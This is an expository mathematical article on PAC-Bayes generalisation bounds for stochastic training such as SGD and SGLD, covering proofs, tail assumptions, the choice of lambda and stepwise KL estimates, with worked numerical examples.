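# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for stochastic training without sub-Gaussian assumptions

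## What does a PAC-Bayes bound say about a model trained with randomness?

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", because the limit holds except with a small probability that the user chooses. The theorem compares two probability distributions over models, a prior fixed before anyone looks at the data and a posterior that training produces. "Bayes" is a looser label, used because the terms prior and posterior come from Bayesian statistics. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, trace the first such bounds to John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues in 1996 and 1997, and the standard form to David McAllester, who developed it between 1998 and 2003.

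The usual proofs assume that certain random quantities take extreme values no more often than a Gaussian variable does. Real losses and gradients may well take them more often. If so, how much of the theorem still holds?

### Loss, gap and one step of training

Write $\ell(w,z)$ for the loss of a model with weights $w$ on an example $z$. It might be 1 when the model misclassifies an image and 0 otherwise (the 0–1 loss), or the squared error of a forecast. The $n$ training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ come independently from one unknown distribution. The population loss $L(w)$ is the average loss on new examples from that distribution, the training loss $\hat L(w)$ is the average on the training examples, and the generalisation gap is the first minus the second:

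$$L(w)=\mathbb{E}_z\,\ell(w,z),\qquad \hat L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,z_i),\qquad \text{gap}(w)=L(w)-\hat L(w).$$

A developer can compute the training loss but not the population loss. A separate test set gives an estimate of the population loss but requires more data, and Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026) point out in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* that a developer who adjusts the algorithm after seeing the test result strictly needs a fresh test set.

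When the weights are chosen without looking at the data, the training loss is an average of $n$ independent values. If those values have finite variance, the training loss is typically within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the expected loss on new data. This reasoning doesn't apply to trained weights, because training chose them for their small loss on these particular examples.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the picking in small steps. At step $k$ it draws a random mini-batch $B_k$ of $b$ training examples, averages their gradients and moves the weights a little way downhill, with step size $\eta_k$:

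$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta_k\,g_k,\qquad g_k=\frac1b\sum_{i\in B_k}\nabla\ell(w_k,z_i).$$

The mini-batch gradient $g_k$ matches the gradient over the full training set only on average. The difference between them is the gradient noise, which is zero when the mini-batch is the full training set.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011, adds a Gaussian kick to every step. In the form that *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives, without its regularisation term, the update is

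$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta_k\,g_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta_k}{\beta}}\;\xi_k,\qquad \xi_k\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature: the smaller $\beta$, the stronger the kick. With $\eta_k=0.001$ and $\beta=50{,}000$, each weight receives a push with standard deviation 0.0002 per step. The recipe imitates a physical process, the Langevin diffusion, in which a particle slides downhill while heat jostles it. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) derives SGLD by chopping that process into discrete steps and putting the mini-batch gradient in place of the full one. So an SGLD run contains two kinds of noise. The added noise is Gaussian because the programmer made it so. The gradient noise has whatever shape the data and the model give it.

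### Posterior, prior and the distance between them

Training twice on the same dataset with different random seeds gives different final weights, because the initial weights, the mini-batch order and any added noise differ. The distribution of the final weights over all possible seeds is the posterior $Q$. It depends on the dataset and includes all the randomness of training. Each run of the training code draws one sample from $Q$, without any use of Bayes' rule. The weights at intermediate steps can be viewed the same way. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) treats the noisy update as acting on a random variable rather than a point, and follows how its distribution evolves.

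The prior $P$ is any distribution over weights that the analyst fixes without looking at the data that the bound uses. It need not express a belief. Frey and colleagues describe it as a free parameter of the bound, which holds for any valid prior and is smaller when the prior is chosen well. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on the initial weights.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior lies from the prior:

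$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{dQ}{dP}(w)\right].$$

The divergence is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For example, suppose there are $M$ possible models, the prior gives each the same probability, and training always ends at the same one. The divergence is then $\ln M$, the information needed to identify one model among $M$.

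For two Gaussians with the same covariance $\sigma^2 I$ and means $m$ and $m_0$, the formula collapses to something very simple:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m,\sigma^2I)\,\|\,\mathcal N(m_0,\sigma^2I)\big)=\frac{\|m-m_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This divergence is a special case of the Gaussian formula that Alquier (2021) uses in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. When the variances agree, the terms that depend explicitly on the number of weights cancel, leaving half the squared distance between the means, measured in units of the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$. A divergence of 5,000 nats means that training moved the mean by $100\,\sigma$. In a network with a million weights, that is a root-mean-square shift of $0.1\,\sigma$ per weight.

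The divergence is infinite whenever the posterior gives positive probability to a set of weights to which the prior gives none. This happens with ordinary SGD from a fixed starting point if the prior is Gaussian. There are finitely many possible mini-batch sequences, so there are finitely many possible endpoints, and a Gaussian prior gives any finite set of points probability zero. SGLD adds noise that spreads out the endpoints and makes the divergence finite in ordinary cases, which is a major reason theorists like it.

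### The bound for losses between 0 and 1

Let the loss take values in $[0,1]$, let $n\ge 8$, and fix a prior $P$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the dataset, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[L(w)-\hat L(w)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the gap averaged over the randomness of training. The right side shrinks with more data and grows when the posterior is further from the prior or when more confidence is required. The guarantee holds for every posterior simultaneously, so a user can look at the data, train however seems best, compute the divergence afterwards and still rely on the result, as long as the prior was chosen without looking at the data.

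McAllester's original bound had worse constants. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013), first circulated in 2004, reduced the term $\ln(2n)$ in an earlier bound to $\ln(2\sqrt n)$. Maurer called the gain unspectacular, but at $n=10{,}000$ it lowers the failure probability of a given bound from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000.

One set of numbers will serve as the running example: $n=50{,}000$ training images, a divergence of 5,000 nats and $\delta=0.05$. The logarithm comes to 9.1, and the bound is

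$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}000+9.1}{100{,}000}}\approx 0.22.$$

With probability at least 95% over the choice of training set, if the posterior's average training error is 5%, its average error on new images is at most about 27%. These inputs are realistic for small networks. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) trained networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and obtained divergences between roughly 0.03 and 0.16 nats per training example. The example here uses 0.1.

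Nearly all of the 0.22 comes from the divergence; the bound would be below 0.01 if the divergence were zero. If the divergence were 100,000 nats, twice the number of examples, the bound would exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway.

The square-root bound is a simplification of Maurer's theorem, which bounds the KL divergence between two coin flips. One lands heads with probability equal to the average training loss, the other with probability equal to the average population loss. The square-root form follows by Pinsker's inequality, and most of the theory uses it because it is easier to use in algebra. In the running example, with 5% training error, solving Maurer's inequality numerically gives at most 21% error on new images, compared with 27% from the square-root form.

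### Three kinds of guarantee

The bound above averages over the seeds but not the datasets. Other theorems average over both or neither, and the three kinds are easy to confuse.

An expected-value bound limits the gap averaged over datasets as well as seeds. For losses in $[0,1]$ the classical version is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[L(w)-\hat L(w)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{I(w;S)}{2n}},$$

where $S$ is the dataset and $I(w;S)$ is the mutual information between the dataset and the trained weights, which equals the average divergence of the posterior from its own mean over datasets. No $\delta$ appears. The price of that convenience is that the statement concerns a typical dataset, and a developer has one dataset. A training procedure that generalises perfectly on 99 datasets in 100 and fails completely on the other one, with a gap of 1, has an expected gap of 0.01. Turning such a bound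 into a high-probability one takes extra work and sometimes fails.

The PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability over the dataset, but it still averages over training runs, so it too can hide rare bad runs. For example, 99 good runs and one disastrous run on the same data also average to 0.01.

A single-draw bound limits the generalisation gap of the particular weights that training produced, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the dataset and the training randomness together. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) notes that this is usually the bound people want, since in practice they draw a single model, but that it is also the hardest of these bounds to obtain. For losses in $[0,1]$, the formula is almost the same as before, except that $\ln\frac{dQ}{dP}(w)$, evaluated at the drawn weights, replaces its average, the KL divergence. However, the bound covers only one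 training procedure fixed in advance, not all posteriors simultaneously.

For equal-covariance Gaussians, the log-ratio at the drawn weights is exactly Gaussian, with mean equal to the divergence and variance equal to twice the divergence. In the running example, its mean is 5,000 and its standard deviation is 100. A draw two standard deviations above the mean raises the bound from 0.224 to 0.228. Using the log-ratio instead of the divergence therefore hardly matters for this posterior, but it may matter a good deal for an actual SGD posterior, whose density nobody can write down.

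### What "high probability" buys

In a loose sense, any statement that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ holds with high probability. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) follows a stricter convention and reserves the phrase for bounds that grow with $\ln(1/\delta)$ rather than with a power of $1/\delta$. The difference is mild at $\delta=0.05$, where $\sqrt{1/\delta}$ is about 4.5 and $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ is about 1.7, but at $\delta=10^{-6}$ they are 1,000 and about 3.7.

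Suppose we fix the weights in advance, so that the divergence plays no part, and want to bound how far the training loss on 50,000 examples might fall below the population loss, with $\delta=10^{-6}$. Using only the fact that the loss has standard deviation at most 1/2, Chebyshev's inequality gives $0.5\times1{,}000/\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx2.2$, which is vacuous for a loss in $[0,1]$. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses that range, gives $\sqrt{\ln(10^6)/100{,}000}\approx0.012$. Chebyshev's inequality would require about 1.8 billion examples to give the same bound.

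Trying many priors can require a one-in-a-million failure probability for each bound. An analyst who tries 50,000 priors and wants all the resulting bounds to hold together with probability 95% can guarantee this by dividing the 5% failure probability equally among them, which leaves $0.05/50{,}000=10^{-6}$ for each. Because the failure probability enters the bound through a logarithm, the running example's bound rises only from 0.2238 to 0.2241.

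### The ladder of tails

The results so far assume a loss between 0 and 1, but squared error and cross-entropy are unbounded. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, grows without limit as the model's probability for the right answer approaches zero. For unbounded losses, the bound depends on how often very large values occur. The proofs measure this with the moment generating function, which is the expectation of $\exp(\lambda X)$ for a random variable $X$, as a function of $\lambda$. The conditions in the literature can be ordered from strictest to weakest. In the table, $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and the sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential conditions apply to $X$ after subtracting its mean.

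| Condition on $X$ | What it requires | Example | Chance of a value above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | $X$ stays in a fixed interval | 0–1 loss | 0 |
| Sub-Gaussian with parameter $s$ | moment generating function at most $\exp(\lambda^2s^2/2)$ for every $\lambda$ | $Z$ | about $10^{-2174}$ |
| Sub-exponential | moment generating function finite for $\lambda$ near zero | $Z^2$, a squared error | about $10^{-23}$ |
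| Finite $p$-th moment, $p\ge2$ | the average of the $p$-th power of the size of $X$ is finite | $e^Z$, the log-normal | about $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Infinite variance | $X$ has a mean, but its square does not | Pareto variable with tail $x^{-1.5}$ for $x\ge1$ | $10^{-3}$ |

Every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian, with $s$ at most half the width of its interval, so a loss in $[0,1]$ has $s\le 1/2$. Every sub-Gaussian variable is sub-exponential, and every sub-exponential variable has finite moments of every order. The converses are all false, and the failure of the last one matters most. The log-normal variable $e^Z$ has a finite $p$-th moment, $e^{p^2/2}$, for every $p$, but the expectation of $\exp(\lambda e^Z)$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$ because $\exp(\lambda e^z)$ grows faster than the Gaussian density decays. A proof that needs a finite moment generating function at some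 positive $\lambda$ therefore doesn't cover every variable with finite moments. In the table, only the log-normal and Pareto variables are heavy-tailed in the sense that their moment generating functions are infinite at every positive $\lambda$.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues surveyed earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for losses with more general tails and found that most had at least one of four weaknesses. Some lost the logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$, and some contained terms that often failed to shrink with more data. Others shrank more slowly than McAllester's bound when applied to bounded losses, or relied on a parameter that the user must set before seeing the data.

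A sub-Gaussian assumption can apply to the loss of fixed weights as the example $z$ varies over fresh data (a loss-tail assumption) or to the size of the gradient noise during training (a noise-tail assumption). Neither implies the other. Full-batch gradient descent on a squared error with infinite variance has no gradient noise, so it satisfies any noise-tail condition, but the loss fails every loss-tail condition that requires finite variance. A classifier scored by its error rate has a loss in $[0,1]$, which satisfies the strictest loss-tail condition however large the noise was in the cross-entropy gradients used to train it.

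## How is the bound proved, and which sub-Gaussian assumptions does it use?

For an unbounded loss, the standard PAC-Bayes proof makes one assumption about tails. For every fixed $w$, the loss $\ell(w,z)$ on a fresh example $z$ must be sub-Gaussian, with the same parameter $s$ for all $w$. Alquier gives the proof for bounded losses, and it also works for unbounded sub-Gaussian losses if $s$ replaces half the width of the interval containing the loss.

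### The proof

Fix some weights $w$ before the data arrive, and pick a number $\lambda>0$. The gap at $w$ is an average of $n$ independent terms, so its moment generating function is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}(w)}=\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{z}\,e^{\frac{\lambda}{n}\left(L(w)-\ell(w,z)\right)}\;\le\;e^{\lambda^2s^2/(2n)}.$$

The sub-Gaussian condition bounds each of the $n$ factors by $\exp(\lambda^2s^2/(2n^2))$. The rest of the proof does not depend on the tails of the loss.

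Next, average both sides over weights drawn from the prior $P$, and swap the order of the two expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}(w)}\;\le\;e^{\lambda^2s^2/(2n)}.$$

The swap is valid only if $P$ is the same for every dataset, so the prior cannot depend on the data. Consider a network that memorises random yes-or-no labels, with an error of 0 on the training data and 0.5 on new data. If the prior could equal this network's posterior, the divergence would be zero, and at $n=50{,}000$ the bound on the gap would be about 0.005, when the real gap is 0.5.

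The inner average, $\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}(w)}$, is a positive random quantity that depends only on the dataset. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive variable exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean: with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}(w)}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda^2s^2}{2n}+\ln\frac1\delta.$$

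The $\ln(1/\delta)$ term comes from applying Markov's inequality to an exponential. The inequality introduces a factor of $1/\delta$, and taking the logarithm turns this factor into a small added term. Applying the inequality to the square of the gap instead would leave a power of $1/\delta$ in the bound.

So far the argument covers only weights drawn from the prior. The step to the posterior is the change of measure. For any function $h$ of the weights and any posterior $Q$ with finite divergence from $P$,

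$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,h(w)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{h(w)}.$$

Alquier credits the general form to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, and the case of finitely many models to Solomon Kullback. The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\,e^{h}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,e^{\,h-\ln\frac{dQ}{dP}}\;\ge\;e^{\,\mathbb{E}_Q h-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}.$$

The first inequality rewrites an average over $P$ as an average over $Q$, dropping any region to which $Q$ assigns zero probability. The second follows from Jensen's inequality, since the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Informally, a posterior can concentrate on weights where $h$ is unusually large, but this increases its KL divergence from $P$, measured in nats.

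Setting $h=\lambda\,\text{gap}$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[L(w)-\hat L(w)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda s^2}{2n}.$$

The bound holds for all posteriors at once because the unlucky datasets were already set aside at Markov's inequality, before any $Q$ appeared.

Alquier proves the other two kinds of guarantee with small changes to the same argument. For a single-draw bound, he stops the change of measure before Jensen's inequality and applies Markov's inequality to the dataset and the drawn weights jointly. For an expected-value bound, he replaces Markov's inequality with Jensen's, so the bound does not contain $\delta$.

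### Choosing λ

The right side of the bound has one term that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows and one that grows with it. They balance at $\lambda^*=\sqrt{2n(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))}/s$, where the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}{n}}.$$

A loss between 0 and 1 has $s=1/2$, which makes this McAllester's square-root bound without the $2\sqrt n$ inside the logarithm. In the running example, with $n=50{,}000$, a divergence of 5,000 nats and $\delta=0.05$, a loss with $s=1$ gives $\lambda^*\approx22{,}400$ and a bound of about 0.45.

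However, $\lambda^*$ depends on the divergence, which is generally unknown until training has finished. For each $\lambda$, Markov's inequality gives a bound that can fail on a different set of datasets, and each set has probability at most $\delta$. If $\lambda$ is chosen after seeing the data, the dataset must avoid all of these sets, and the proof does not limit the probability of their union. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues find this invalid choice of $\lambda$ in two published sub-Gaussian bounds, one by Guedj and Pujol and one by Hellström and Durisi, who later corrected theirs. An expected-value bound avoids the problem because its best $\lambda$ depends on the average divergence over datasets, which is a fixed number.

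A rough guess at $\lambda$ works well. If the guess is off by a factor $c$ in either direction, the bound grows by the factor $(c+1/c)/2$, so a guess twice too large raises it by 25%. A short list of candidates is therefore enough, such as the eight values obtained by doubling from 800 to 102,400. Each candidate is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/8$. By the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities, all eight inequalities hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the user may look at the data before choosing the candidate with the smallest bound. The term $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(8/\delta)$, which raises it from 3.0 to 5.1, a small change compared with the 5,000 nats of divergence. In the running example the best candidate is 25,600, and the bound is 0.452 instead of 0.447.

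The spacing of the grid has a small effect on the bound. Alquier points out that the candidates $1,2,\dots,n$ add $\ln n$ to the divergence, while powers of $e$ up to $n$ add only about $\ln\ln n$. For 50,000 examples, these terms are 10.8 and 2.4.

### Published versions

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, avoid the problem by fixing $\lambda=n$. Their bound on the gap is

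$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}+\frac{s^2}{2},$$

which never falls below $s^2/2$ however much data there is. They had a reason to accept this. For fixed $\lambda$, the posterior that minimises the bound has a density proportional to $P(w)\,e^{-\lambda\hat L(w)}$. When $\lambda=n$ and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, that is exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. In *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019), too, the link to Bayesian inference is what makes the choice interesting despite the lack of convergence. Germain and colleagues also consider $\lambda=\sqrt n$ for bounded losses, and there the bound does go to zero for a fixed divergence. But in the running example, with $s=1$, that choice gives a bound of about 22. Convergence as $n$ grows says little about a divergence in the thousands at $n=50{,}000$.

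*Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2017) removes the leftover $s^2/2$ by using a grid. It assumes the divergence is at most $M$, makes a series of guesses at the divergence, each double the last, up to $M$, and computes one $\lambda$ for each guess. This adds an extra $\ln\ln M$ inside the square root.

Both papers state the sub-Gaussian condition in a form that is too weak for their proofs. The condition averages the moment generating function over both the data and weights drawn from the prior, and the proofs then factor this average into a product over examples. That step is invalid because the $n$ terms share the same random $w$ and are independent only once $w$ is fixed. The resulting bounds can be false. Suppose one tenth of the prior's probability lies on weights whose loss on each example is $+1$ or $-1$, decided by a single fair coin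 toss that all those weights share, and the rest lies on weights with constant loss. The averaged condition holds with $s\approx0.41$, although the parameter on that tenth is 1. A posterior confined to that tenth can have a divergence from the prior of only $\ln 10$. For large $n$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the square-root formula with $s=0.41$ then fails on about one dataset in a hundred, although $\delta$ allows only one in a million. Requiring the condition at every fixed $w$ repairs both proofs.

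Dupuis and Şimşekli (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed SDEs through the Fractional Fokker-Planck Equation*, do require it at every $w$, and they get rid of $\lambda$ altogether. They apply the change of measure to $h=a\,n\,\text{gap}^2$ with $a=1/(4s^2)$. The sub-Gaussian condition gives $\mathbb{E}_S\,e^{h}\le3$, and the rest of the proof goes through as before, ending at

$$2s\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac3\delta}{n}}.$$

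The leading constant is $\sqrt2$ times larger than in the ideal formula, mostly because of the choice of $a$. The argument works for any $a$ below $1/(2s^2)$. Setting $a$ to 99.9% of that limit raises the constant 3 to 1,999 but lowers the bound in the running example from 0.633 to 0.448.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues get almost the same result with a different method. They group the possible outcomes by the size of the divergence, in steps of one nat up to $n$, and use the best $\lambda$ for each group. Making the bound hold for all $n$ groups at once and rounding the divergence up to the next nat changes $\ln(1/\delta)$ to $\ln(en/\delta)$. Their method doesn't require an explicit formula for the best $\lambda$, which helps with losses that are not sub-Gaussian.

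The table compares these bounds in the running example with $s=1$, taking the sub-Gaussian condition to hold at every fixed $w$.

| Version | Bound on the average gap | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal $\lambda$, chosen after seeing the data (not proved) | $\sqrt{2s^2(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$ | 0.447 |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, for divergences up to $n$ | $\sqrt{2s^2(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(en/\delta))/n}$ | 0.448 |
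| Grid of eight values | smallest of the eight bounds, with $\ln(8/\delta)$ | 0.452 |
| Germain and colleagues | $(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/n+s^2/2$ | 0.600 |
| Dupuis and Şimşekli | $2s\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(3/\delta))/n}$ | 0.633 |
| Mou and colleagues | of order $s\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln M)/n}$ | constant not stated |

The fixed choice $\lambda=n$ gives a tighter bound than Dupuis and Şimşekli's here only because the dataset is small relative to the divergence. With ten times as many examples and the same divergence, their bound falls to 0.20, while the fixed choice still gives 0.51.

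A better treatment of $\lambda$ would tighten the bound only a little. In *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, Hellström and Guedj (2023) study a family of bounds that differ in how they measure the discrepancy between training and population loss. They show that, for sub-Gaussian losses, no bound in this family can be smaller than the ideal formula in the first row. A smaller bound therefore requires a smaller divergence, a smaller $s$, or more information about the loss than its sub-Gaussian parameter.

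### Where the training noise enters

The sub-Gaussian condition in this proof concerns fixed weights and fresh data, so it does not depend on how the model is trained. Training enters the proof only at the change of measure, as the posterior $Q$, and the change-of-measure inequality holds for every $Q$ with a finite divergence from the prior. The proof therefore needs no assumption about the tails of the mini-batch gradient noise, which may be Gaussian, have infinite variance or be absent.

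Dupuis and Şimşekli model training in continuous time with α-stable noise, which has infinite variance, but still assume a sub-Gaussian loss. The two assumptions are compatible, partly because the loss in the bound can differ from the loss used for training. For example, a classifier can train on cross-entropy while the bound applies to its error rate.

SGLD adds Gaussian noise at every step, but this does not make the loss sub-Gaussian, so Mou and colleagues must still assume that it is for their PAC-Bayes bound on SGLD. Their estimate of the divergence, however, depends on the mini-batch gradients only through their average squared length.

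Gradient noise can still weaken the guarantee. It can raise the training loss that the algorithm reaches, which raises the guaranteed population loss by the same amount. It can also move the posterior further from the prior. In the running example, if a noisier run moves the mean of the Gaussian posterior twice as far from the initial weights and the spread stays the same, the divergence rises from 5,000 to 20,000 nats and the bound doubles to 0.89.

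The divergence of the posterior from the prior can be infinite. For any Gaussian prior, setting $h(w)=c\|w\|^2$ in the change-of-measure inequality, with $c$ small enough, makes the prior's term finite. If the posterior has infinite variance, the left side is infinite, so the divergence must be too. Heavy-tailed training noise can therefore make a bound infinite even when every assumption in the proof holds. Dupuis and Şimşekli address this by using a heavy-tailed prior.

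The loss-tail assumption fails even for linear regression with squared error when the inputs and label noise are Gaussian. At fixed weights $w$, the prediction error is Gaussian, so its square is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. The scale of the loss also grows as $w$ moves away from the true coefficients, so no single parameter covers all $w$. Germain and colleagues handle this example under a weaker sub-gamma condition, which bounds the moment generating function only for $\lambda$ below some threshold.

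### What breaks without a moment generating function

A two-sided bound limits the gap in both directions, so it also controls how far the training loss can rise above the population loss. The obvious proof runs the argument a second time with the sign of the gap reversed. Each factor in the product is then

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,e^{\frac{\lambda}{n}\left(\ell(w,z)-L(w)\right)}.$$

Suppose the loss is a Pareto variable that exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$. It has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, but this expectation is infinite for every positive $\lambda$. More data shrinks $\lambda/n$ but never to zero, so the product remains infinite. Markov's inequality then gives no finite limit, and the change of measure gives no finite bound on the reversed gap. This holds for any posterior and any positive $\lambda$ if the prior gives such weights positive probability. Dupuis and Şimşekli's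 proof fails at the same step, because the expectation of $e^{a\,n\,\text{gap}^2}$ is infinite for every positive $a$.

The problem lies in the loss as well as the method of proof, because no proof can give this loss a sub-Gaussian guarantee against the training loss rising above its expected value. With 50,000 examples and fixed weights, a single loss above 125,000 raises the training loss from its expected 1.5 to above 2.5. That happens with probability about $3\times10^{-11}$, but if the loss were sub-Gaussian with $s^2=0.75$, the probability would be at most about $10^{-14{,}476}$.

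However, rare huge losses in the training set make the training loss too high, while a user who wants an upper bound on the population loss is worried about a training loss that is too low. For a nonnegative loss, $L(w)-\ell(w,z)$ never exceeds $L(w)$, so the exponential moment in the one-sided proof is finite even for the Pareto loss.

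## How is the KL term computed when noise is added during training?

The distribution of the final weights of an SGLD run has no known closed form, because each gradient step reshapes it in a way that depends on the whole loss surface. But given the current weights and the mini-batch, the next weights are exactly Gaussian, since the step adds Gaussian noise to a known vector. Most estimates of the KL divergence therefore sum the contributions of single steps over the whole path of weights.

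### From the final weights to the path

The analyst first chooses a second noisy process, the prior path. It starts from the same distribution as training and adds the same noise, but at each step it uses some other vector $g'$ in place of the mini-batch gradient $g$. The distribution of its endpoint, $P_T$, serves as the prior. Write $Q_{0:T}$ and $P_{0:T}$ for the distributions of the entire paths, and $Q_{k+1|0:k}$ for the distribution of the next weights given all the weights so far. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, use

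$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_T\|P_T)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q_{0:T}\|P_{0:T})\;=\;\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_{k+1|0:k}\,\|\,P_{k+1|0:k})\big].$$

The inequality holds because the final weights are part of the path, and discarding the rest of the path cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart. The equality is the chain rule for the KL divergence, with the expectation taken over actual training runs. Negrea and colleagues credit this stepwise treatment of noisy training to a 2018 paper by Ankit Pensia, Varun Jog and Po-Ling Loh.

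In a single step, both processes start from the same weights $w$. Training moves the mean to $w-\eta g$ and the prior path moves it to $w-\eta g'$, and both add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The formula for two Gaussians with equal covariance gives a one-step divergence of

$$\frac{\eta^2\|g-g'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\beta\eta}{4}\,\|g-g'\|^2,$$

where the second form uses SGLD's noise variance, $\sigma^2=2\eta/\beta$.

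If $\eta=\sigma=0.01$ and $\|g-g'\|=1$, each step adds half a nat to the KL term, so 10,000 steps add 5,000 nats, the same divergence as in the running example. With 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap is again 0.22.

The inequality between endpoint and path can be tight or very loose. Suppose both processes start at the same point, $g'=0$, and $g$ is the same unit vector at every step. After 10,000 steps the mean has moved by 100 and the accumulated noise has standard deviation 1, so the divergence of the final weights is 5,000 nats, exactly the path sum. If $g$ instead flips its sign at every step, the moves cancel and the divergence of the final weights is zero, but the path sum is still 5,000 nats.

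These settings correspond to an inverse temperature of only $\beta=200$, so the noise is large. In a network with a million weights, the noise moves the weights a distance of about 10 at each step, while a gradient of length 1 moves them 0.01. Weaker noise makes the path sum larger. At $\beta=50{,}000$ with the same step size, the sum is 1.25 million nats and the bound is vacuous.

### Only the mean square of the gradients enters

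The one-step formula applies to one particular mini-batch. Because the KL divergence is convex, averaging over the random choice of mini-batch gives a valid upper bound. If $g'$ does not depend on the mini-batch, the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g-g'\|^2=\|\nabla\hat L(w)-g'\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|g-\nabla\hat L(w)\|^2.$$

The last term is the mean squared length of the gradient noise. The divergence depends on the gradient noise only through this term, so the calculation needs no assumption about the noise's tails beyond a finite second moment. Suppose $g'=0$, the full gradient has length 1 and the gradient noise has mean squared length 3. The divergence is then 20,000 nats, compared with 5,000 without gradient noise, and the bound doubles to 0.45. These values are the same whether the gradient noise is Gaussian or has an infinite third moment, but the added noise must be Gaussian.

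For a fixed dataset and fixed weights, there are finitely many mini-batches, so the noise is bounded. Its second moment, averaged over runs, can be infinite only if the weights move often enough into regions with arbitrarily large gradients.

The bound contains an average over training runs, and a developer who estimates it from three or four runs may miss rare, very large gradients. A single-draw bound does not require this estimate. If the prior path uses no data, the developer can compute the log-ratio of the two path densities from the gradients and added noise of the actual run.

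### Choosing the prior path

The simplest choice is $g'=0$, which makes the prior path a Gaussian random walk that uses no data at all. Mou and colleagues work with Gaussian priors of this kind. For losses that are sub-Gaussian at every fixed $w$, their PAC-Bayes theorem for SGLD bounds the gap, with high probability over the dataset, by an expression of order

$$s\sqrt{\frac{\beta\sum_k \eta_k\,r_k\,\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2+\ln(T/\delta)}{n}},$$

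leaving out a doubly logarithmic term. The factors $r_k\le1$ discount early steps. Without weight decay the discount is mild, and at a constant step size the bound grows like $\sqrt{T/n}$. The theorem also assumes that the gradients have some uniform upper limit, but this limit appears only inside the double logarithm.

With a data-free prior path, the entire distance that training covers adds to the KL term, including the part that any dataset from the same source would have produced. A prior path that can predict most of the gradient avoids this penalty.

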